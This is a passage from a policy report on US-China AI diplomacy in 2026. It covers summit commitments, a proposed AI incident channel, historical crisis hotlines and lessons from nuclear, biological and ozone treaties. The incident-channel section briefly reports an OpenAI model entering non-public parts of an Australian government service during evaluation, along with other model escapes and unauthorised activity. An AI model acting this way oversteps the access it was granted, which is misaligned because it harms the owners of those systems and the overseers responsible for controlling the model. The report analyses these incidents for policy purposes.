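The June suspension partly meets Beijing's apparent demand that American rules bind American companies, since few governments have removed a leading company's best product from the market so quickly. But because the rules are secret, Chinese officials can't tell whether Washington was enforcing a safety standard or punishing a company that had annoyed the Pentagon. They could predict what Washington would do next time only if it was enforcing a standard.

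Measures that reassure Beijing can also discourage American labs from being candid. A public investigation of OpenAI shows foreigners that the company isn't above the law, but it may also lead OpenAI to write less down. Clear rules would reduce this conflict. If Washington published in advance which incidents would lead to a suspension and for how long, a lab could report an escape more safely, and Beijing could check whether Washington followed its own rules.

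The legal problem is harder, because Washington can promise only what it can make its companies do. Commerce's action against Anthropic seems to have relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as exporting it, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests that this law fits the case poorly. Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had already rescinded, in May 2025, the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights.

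Export law is an even worse fit for a slowdown. It might keep a lab's foreign staff away from a model, but it offers no obvious way to stop American citizens from training one in an American data centre. The legal forum Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully create mandatory licensing without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. Labs have gone along with the government's requests so far, partly to avoid something worse. A lab that stood to lose tens of billions of dollars by stopping a training run would have more reason to sue, and Beijing would have to consider that an American judge might end the agreement.

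### Who could keep or undo an American promise

An American promise could take several forms, which differ in how easily a later government could escape them.

| Form | Who must approve it | Who can end it | Whether it binds the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord with companies | The president and the companies | Either side | Hardly |
| Executive order | The president | Any later president | Only as far as existing law allows |
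| Act of Congress | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto | A later act, or the courts | Yes |
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | In practice, a later president | Often only after Congress passes a law to carry it out |

Everything Washington had done to restrain its labs by November 2026 rested on presidential or agency action. A later president can undo such measures, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order. In 2018 he also took the United States out of the nuclear deal that Barack Obama had made with Iran three years earlier, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Chinese negotiators will know from this case that the United States might still withdraw from an agreement even if inspectors confirmed that China was complying.

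Trump's term ends in January 2029. Plan A would need one or two years just to prepare its monitoring equipment, so a bargain signed in 2027 might not be fully checkable until his successor took office. That successor might want more restraint than Trump does, or less. The James Madison Institute, which favours voluntary testing, warns that any power to block models will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Labs have the same reason to be nervous about accepting controls, even from a president they trust.

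Congress could do more than anyone else to make a promise last. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Members have introduced two early bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Court review would let a lab delay a restriction, which might worry Beijing, but once a restriction survived in court, the next company would find it much harder to challenge. Congress could also make it harder for a president to leave an agreement. In 2023 it barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the Senate's approval or a new law, although no president has tested the ban.

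Trump would probably have to sign any such law, and he has complained that Congress wants to regulate the AI industry "out of business" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry 'Out of Business'*). A president who wanted to keep every option open would have little reason to sign. So if Trump asked Congress for the power to stop a dangerous training run, and accepted limits on how he could use it, that would be good evidence that he wanted restraint.

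The states have filled some of the gap. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, alleging inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. As the Center for American Progress noted, state investigations and the coming Illinois audits also help to answer Beijing's demand for binding rules. But the administration has been trying to remove rules of this kind. In December 2025, Trump signed an order to discourage state AI regulation and seek a federal law that would override it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If Congress overrode the Illinois law without requiring audits itself, Washington would lose one of its better answers to Beijing.

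Even if Beijing didn't expect an American promise to survive the next election, it might accept one that covered a short enough period. The two governments could agree to six-month limits and renew them only after each had checked that the other complied. China would then be relying mainly on the current president. Before the labs had to accept longer limits, they would also learn whether officials applied the short ones evenly.

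## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

By early December 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel for urgent warnings. Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. None of these commitments slows AI development in either country.

### The record before 2026

In November 2023 the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to work together to understand the risks. They made no commitments that an outsider could check.

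The two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun (2026) wrote in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the meeting made AI a standing item in talks between them. But Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that they then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

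The most specific commitment from this period came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their official accounts of the meeting. Neither could inspect the other's command systems to check compliance, but neither had much reason to cheat, since few leaders would want software to start a nuclear war.

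### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's statement gave no date or agenda for the talks.

The first session took place in September, on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. It was part of the eighth round of trade talks, and China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

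Attaching AI to the trade talks makes the dialogue less likely to lapse as it did after Geneva, because the trade negotiators meet often and have direct access to both leaders. But the same officials are bargaining over tariffs and rare earths, and either side could hold up work on AI to win concessions on other issues. Trade officials are also unlikely to know how a model escapes from a test environment, so the dialogue's value will depend partly on whom they bring.

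### The two September texts

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Two days later, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The AI passages match almost sentence for sentence, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together.

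The White House and the Chinese ministry both describe a dialogue for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and an agreement to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), while the Chinese ministry wrote "in November 2026".

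The two announcements differ mainly in what they call the technology. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House added that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list includes neither that agreement nor the term. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. He seems to use it for AI in general, not only for superintelligence in the usual sense.

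This is probably harmless, but it could cause trouble if one government later claimed that an accident with a fairly ordinary model was not an "SI incident". It is also a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one side has announced.

Officials disagreed more clearly when they explained the results. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The phrase does not obviously cover loss of control. Wang also said the two countries should draw on their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", but any serious inspection scheme would require them to guard against each other.

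Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A president who held this view would probably dislike a joint body that could order an American lab to stop training, though two countries could agree on a limit without creating global governance.

The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The promise does not mention AI, but the memorandum could help if an AI system caused a military scare.

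### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua does not report that Trump agreed.

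BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not discussed a definition. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account, and it is unclear what the guardrails would be. They might be the September commitments under another name. Until one of the governments publishes details, the guardrails are better treated as a reported agreement than as a commitment.

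The understanding about military AI is better sourced, but again only from the American side. Bessent described it on television the day after the summit, and AsiaOne quotes several versions of what he said. In the broadest, people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the narrowest, neither country should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. The broad version would apply to a drone choosing its own target, but the narrow one might permit that if a person had ordered the operation.

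Xinhua's account mentions neither version, and neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Beijing may have accepted the principle in conversation without wanting to publish a commitment, or it may not regard the conversation as an agreement. In either case, Chinese officials could disown Bessent's version more easily than the 2024 nuclear statement.

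Even a published rule would be very hard to check. A weapon that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, because the difference may be a software setting. A person can also count as "involved" while approving hundreds of computer-chosen targets a day, with a few seconds for each. Both militaries would probably follow the narrow version anyway, since commanders want to decide when their forces go to war. They would be more tempted to break the broad version, especially when defending against missiles or drone swarms, where waiting for a person could mean reacting too late.

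### The November dialogue and the Miami meeting

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting. Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks mentions a separate session on AI.

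If the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange, the two governments met their deadline, but with a few remarks between presidents rather than the technical discussion many specialists had hoped for. Officials may also have met without announcing it. The exchange was the only part of the AI agreement with a date, so it should have been the easiest to check.

Trump and Xi expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, that meeting would have to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which may leave little time for AI. Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so a wider agreement there looks unlikely.

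### What each commitment requires

The table sets out what the two governments, or officials speaking for them, have described since September.

| Commitment | Who must do what | By when | How outsiders would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments exchange views on risks and benefits | November 2026 for the next exchange | One of them announces that it happened |
| Incident channel | Both governments set up a line for warnings | No public date | They announce its opening, or a warning becomes public |
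| Military crisis memorandum | The two militaries conclude it | "As soon as possible" | They announce or publish it |
| Preventing misuse, in Wang's account | Both governments, in unspecified ways | No date | They would have no clear way to tell |
| Human involvement in military action, in Bessent's account | Each military keeps a person involved | No date | They would have no reliable way to tell |
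| "Minimum guardrails", as reported | Unspecified | No date | They could not tell without knowing what the guardrails are |

None of these commitments would stop labs from training larger models as fast as their chips allow. The closest thing to restraint was a proposal for checks on advanced systems before their release, which Bessent expected the American side to raise in November. China's public summary had not listed it, and the official Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention it. Such checks might delay a few releases but would not necessarily slow the work inside the labs.

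### What an incident warning would have to do

The incident channel is the most practical of these commitments. It addresses the risk that one country's AI system will escape and do damage in the other, whose government might mistake the accident for an attack.

Something similar has already happened to an American ally. In June, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the model had entered a Chinese health ministry's network instead, many officials in Beijing would probably have assumed that it was spying.

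A warning would help only if Beijing believed it, and American spies who had been caught would also call their intrusion an accident. A warning should therefore be more convincing if it comes before Beijing notices anything. Suppose Beijing initially thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would give such an early warning in 60 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, the warning should raise Beijing's estimate that the intrusion was an accident to about 92 per cent. If Washington instead waited until Beijing complained, it might claim an accident in 95 per cent of real accidents and 80 per cent of attacks, so the claim should raise Beijing's estimate only to about 54 per cent.

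An early warning requires the lab to notice the escape quickly and tell its government, which must then tell the rival government. OpenAI would not have managed this in July, because Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. An American lab might also hesitate to tell officials who could suspend its model.

The governments would also need to agree on what to report through the channel. If they reported every case of unauthorised activity like those OpenAI disclosed in 2026, the people reading the warnings might soon stop taking them seriously. But if they reported only disasters, a case like the Australian one would be left out, and Beijing might decide for itself what had happened when it found the intruder.

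As of mid-November, neither government had publicly said what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do after a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one government could misread a technical event as an attack. Officials may have settled some of this in private, but the labs would still need to know what counts as a reportable incident so that they could recognise one.

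### Earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing

The two countries have had crisis lines since 1998, when they opened a direct link between their presidents. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take the call until a week after the bombing.

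In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, Chinese officials did not answer calls from American diplomats trying to learn what had happened to the crew.

A telephone link between the two defence ministries followed in 2008. Beijing has withdrawn military contacts of this kind in protest. It cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking. The two militaries resumed high-level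 contact only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

Kurt Campbell, then Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotlines, the phones had "rung in an empty room" for hours.

Chinese officials have some reasons besides indifference for not answering crisis calls. An officer who answers may not be able to say anything until the Party's leaders decide on a position, and the leaders may not yet know what happened. Chinese officers have also long suspected that dependable crisis lines would make American ship and aircraft crews bolder near China's coast. Refusing a call is also a low-risk way to show anger, at least until a misunderstanding becomes dangerous.

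Some calls have worked. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, America's top military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Intelligence had suggested that Chinese officials feared it was. Both men were available, and neither was trying to punish the other over a recent event.

An AI warning would be easier for Beijing to receive than many of these calls, because it could be a written message that needed no immediate reply. A technician could use it to find and block an escaped agent before senior officials had decided what to say. But the failed call of 1999 is a bad precedent, because Clinton wanted to apologise, not to make a demand. The channel would work best if the people receiving the warnings could act on them without political approval.

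Getting Beijing to send warnings about its own models would be harder. In most of the failures above, Americans were trying to reach Chinese officials who did not want to talk. The AI channel would require those officials to call first and report embarrassing news of their own. American officials might also be slow to report a failure that exposed a secret programme.

### A foundation or a gesture

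Optimists emphasise the September summit's crisis mechanisms and regular talks between officials. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought these were an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xiao similarly thinks practical cooperation on AI can exist alongside competition.

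However, the same ABC News report found no major breakthroughs at the summit. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel. The wider relationship is also fragile. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said that unfinished tariff talks and the American chip restrictions announced just before Shenzhen could test it.

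The 2026 talks have gone further than those of 2024. The governments agreed in May to start a dialogue, held a session in September and published nearly matching texts the same week. Xi kept calling for coordination on AI safety after the new chip restrictions, which is weak evidence against the suspicion that Beijing raises the subject only to get the restrictions lifted.

These commitments are very weak evidence of good faith, though, because a government that planned to race in secret would lose almost nothing by making them. The channel could still prevent a war that neither side wanted, which is reason enough to have it. It might later carry complaints about suspected cheating too, but the two governments would first have to name the people who will answer it and rehearse how they would respond to a warning.

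## What arms control shows about agreements between rivals

Washington and Beijing have never agreed to limit AI development, so the best evidence of how they might behave under a limit comes from agreements on other dangerous technologies. Rivals have kept some of these agreements for decades while deeply distrusting each other, but the Soviet Union signed one while planning to break it. The four cases in this section are useful to compare because they differ in how much a country could gain by cheating and how easily others could find out, but they are too few to settle what would happen with AI.

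| Agreement | Shared interest | Means of checking | Gain from cheating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Less fallout and a better public image | Distant instruments, no inspectors | New weapon designs | Moscow openly resumed testing after almost three years |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Stopping the spread of a cheap weapon | None | A weapon the rival had given up | The Soviet Union cheated from the start, but the treaty remains in force |
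| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Removing missiles that gave little warning | Inspectors, factory monitors and satellites | A small addition to a large arsenal | Both sides destroyed their missiles, and the United States left in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Protecting the ozone layer | Trade reports and air samples | Cheaper chemicals | Members ended nearly all production |

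### A pause that either side could end

The test moratorium is the closest of the four to an AI pause, because each government simply announced that it would stop as long as the others did. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). Fallout frightened people around the world, particularly after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

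All three countries rushed through extra tests before the talks opened on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower complained in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing. It then stopped, and neither superpower tested again for almost three years.

No inspection system held them to this. Scientists from both sides had concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground ones down to five kilotons. But the governments never agreed on who would staff the posts or when inspectors could visit a suspicious site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If Beijing or Washington turns inspectors away, it may likewise be hiding weakness rather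 than violations.

The moratorium lasted partly because neither side wanted the blame for ending it. In 1959 Moscow said it would not test until another country did, TIME reported. That December Eisenhower let the American pledge expire. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he declared the country "free to resume" testing but promised to announce any tests first.

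The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing it would. In a secret estimate that week, *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts wrote that Soviet commanders wanted to test new weapons, especially for missile defence, and that Khrushchev wanted to look tough during the Berlin crisis. They thought he had made the decision in late July, but that workers had been preparing the test sites for many months. An AI pause that rested on announcements, as the testing moratorium did, might also hold for a while. But a party could spend that time building data centres and planning its next training run, then start the run on the day it left the pause.

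In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on a full nuclear test ban and signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Because the treaty left out underground tests, it didn't require inspectors. The superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, which was a gain for public health, but they routinely tested underground and went on developing weapons. A limit on only the largest AI training runs would also be easier to agree on because it would need less inspection, but it might similarly move the competition into smaller runs and research.

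### A ban without inspectors

Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it. Britain had already proposed an international ban. Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union removed on-site inspection and a ban on research from the British draft. American officials doubted that Moscow would accept inspectors. The American negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement", according to Cross (2021).

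At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven of the plants could together begin producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to.

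The decision had domestic causes that a foreign diplomat would have struggled to see. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet biology was behind the West's, and scientists promised new weapons to bring genetic engineering into the country. AI researchers under a pause would have a similar reason to tell their governments that the other side must be cheating and that only a secret programme could keep up.

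The United States kept its side of the agreement, although Moscow couldn't check that either. Washington had already decided that it could do without the weapons, so complying meant giving up little. But after Nixon's announcement, American officials had given Moscow a reason for doubt by using a double agent to send false messages that the programme was continuing in secret. They stopped only in 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the messages had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat.

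In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the American government couldn't prove otherwise. Much firmer evidence came in October 1989, more than 17 years after the signing of the Biological Weapons Convention, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close its biological weapons programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied it existed, though Politburo documents show he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme and promised to end it, but left the officers who had run it in their posts.

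This is a discouraging precedent for AI plans that rely on whistleblowers to find secret state projects. A right to demand inspections might not have been enough either. The later Chemical Weapons Convention lets members call for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none has taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which cites a 2021 source.

### Missiles that inspectors could count

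While Gorbachev was breaking this promise, he kept another, the INF Treaty, which he and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had begun deploying a new type, the SS-20, in the mid-1970s, and the United States had responded by putting its own missiles in Western Europe. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994).

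Inspectors counted each side's missiles soon after the treaty took effect and watched them being destroyed. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the five after that. Up to 30 inspectors lived outside a former missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked the vehicles leaving it. The treaty also banned both countries from interfering with each other's satellites.

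The two treaties come close to a natural experiment, because the same leader, Gorbachev, honoured the one with inspectors and violated the one without. The comparison is imperfect because he had inherited the biological programme, and his officers habitually lied to the Politburo. He also had less to gain by hiding missiles, because both countries kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons and the missile treaty let them reuse the warheads from the missiles they destroyed, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

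There was also some good faith. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and opened some of its most secret sites, which a government planning to cheat would have been very reluctant to do. Because of inspections, Reagan did not have to trust Gorbachev's word, but Gorbachev still had to want the treaty.

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned cruise missile, and by 2017 American officials said Russia had deployed it. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) relays the American explanation that Russia tested the missile to ranges over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships or aircraft, and to shorter ranges from a mobile launcher.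 Each test could be legal, but together they produced a banned weapon. A lab could similarly evade a cap on AI training by splitting a forbidden project into several permitted runs.

Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations. The United States withdrew in August 2019. More inspections might not have saved the treaty, because the old ones covered declared sites and Washington had detected the missile without them. Both countries also had less reason to stay. Moscow had complained since the mid-2000s that neighbours such as China could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building, and Donald Trump also cited China's arsenal. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would face the same problem if a third country came close to matching their most advanced AI.

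### Chemicals that industry could replace

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Every country would suffer if the ozone layer thinned, and none could prevent that alone. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, resisted controls for years but came to support an international limit in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes.

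The Montreal Protocol's terms also gave countries reasons to join, and nearly every country did. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones replace the chemicals. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make it in each country's interest to join and comply.

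Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, where some foam makers had used the chemical because it was cheap. The authorities cracked down and emissions soon fell. The foam makers had gained only a little money by cheating. Monitoring stations in other countries could detect the gas, but a secret AI training run would not release a distinctive gas for them to detect.

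AI companies also have no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. They could keep selling existing models during a pause, and perhaps develop specialised ones for medicine or science, so they would find a ceiling on capability easier to accept than a broad ban. But investors have paid for the prospect of much more powerful systems, and no safer product yet offers the same returns.

### What carries over to AI

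The United States and China could settle most of an AI agreement between themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles. *Agreements Have a Clock* notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake. They could also count advanced AI chips, which only a few companies make. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that concentrating inspections on chips could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled. Others point out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

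Fear of a common disaster helped rivals agree on nuclear arms control, but it is only partly present with AI. By the time governments negotiated over nuclear weapons, people knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and scientists could measure fallout in food. Hatz finds no similar agreement about the dangers of AI. The July break-in alarmed many people, but it killed nobody, and people could still disagree about what it meant.

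Early nuclear history also supports China's worry about being kept in second place. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under the control of an international body. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study argues that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

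### What does not carry over

The missiles the superpowers destroyed had no civilian use, but a country that paused AI would give up new products and perhaps new medicines, and inspectors checking the pause would have to enter ordinary commercial data centres. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe tested how much such civilian uses matter by examining 24 military technologies. They asked how easily outsiders could tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy relied on it.

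Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so states have managed to limit them. States have almost never reached agreements on technologies that are used everywhere and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. In this "dead zone", as Vaynman and Volpe call it, inspectors need very close access in the places where they would learn the most secrets. Daley puts the computing behind frontier AI between missiles and biotechnology. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same machines may serve companies, scientists and intelligence agencies. Software seems closer to the dead zone, which is a good reason to build an agreement around data centres and chips.

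Governments owned the missiles and could order their destruction, but private companies build frontier AI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, adding that "Elon Musk would never slow down". But a law could leave Musk no choice. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can phase out a profitable private product, although it helped greatly that the largest producer had stopped fighting them.

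Software is also much easier to keep secretly than a missile. Inspectors could watch a crew saw a missile in half and know that it would never fly, but they could not be sure that a lab had deleted every copy of a model. An AI agreement can therefore do more to prevent new models than to remove existing ones. Danger is also hard to test for. INF inspectors used a neutron detector to tell missile types apart, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a comparable way to show in advance that an AI system will do harm. Inspectors could measure how much computing a training run used, though that is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

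### Anthropic's appeal to the 1987 treaty

The INF Treaty suggests that inspection can start quickly once leaders want it and the tools exist. American inspectors started work on 1 July 1988, less than seven months after the signing, and Gorbachev had been in power for under three years when he signed. Anthropic cited the treaty in June as evidence that rivals can verify restraint, but warned that such systems had taken decades to build. The superpowers did already have long experience of negotiating and of watching each other by satellite.

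More seriously, the treaty covered one class of weapon and did not restrict the main nuclear competition. Anthropic wants a way to pause the most valuable part of the AI competition, so each side would give up far more and could gain far more by cheating.

The Fudan University researchers object to the comparison on other grounds, arguing that labs can train models covertly in private data centres, whereas nuclear weapons need visible facilities such as missile silos. Anthropic drew the same contrast with silos, but it fits the INF Treaty poorly because the SS-20 and the main American missiles travelled on trucks. Inspectors counted missiles at declared bases and watched factory gates, and inspectors might similarly track AI chips from the factory to the data centre.

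They also say that no pause could cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers working on AI. But the 1963 test ban held between the superpowers even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere. An AI pause could likewise hold while those outside it were well behind, though falling training costs would make this harder every year.

Their best objection is that arms control has mostly dealt with stable technology, while labs now update frontier models within weeks or months, so AI might pass through several generations before negotiators finished. An agreement that limited computing power instead of particular models would not need rewriting after each release, but it would need regular tightening as training became more efficient. The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent because its members can vote to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical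 without every country having to ratify the change.

Rapid AI development also leaves less time to deal with cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a main example in which a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader by secretly advancing. Two years into the pause, it would need less than six months, because both countries would have kept adding computing power. After about 19 months, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than the pause was worth. If monitoring cost half as much, that point would come after about 32 months. These figures rest on assumed payoffs and growth rates, and a pause that also limited new chips should last longer. But Washington took five years to leave the treaty after accusing Russia over its missile, and an AI agreement would probably have to settle such a dispute within months.

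## How rivalry could break an agreement

Washington and Beijing would keep competing after signing an AI agreement. Each would still protect its own companies, keep its military secrets and try to guess what the other was hiding. Any of these could break the agreement, often without either government intending it.

### Chip controls

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to feel safer make another feel less safe. American limits on chip sales are probably the best example in AI.

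On 16 November 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department again tightened its limits on China's access to American AI chips. The United States already banned sales of its best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres elsewhere. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face additional licensing requirements. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the department described these changes as a way to stop companies from getting around existing limits.

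A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the same rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

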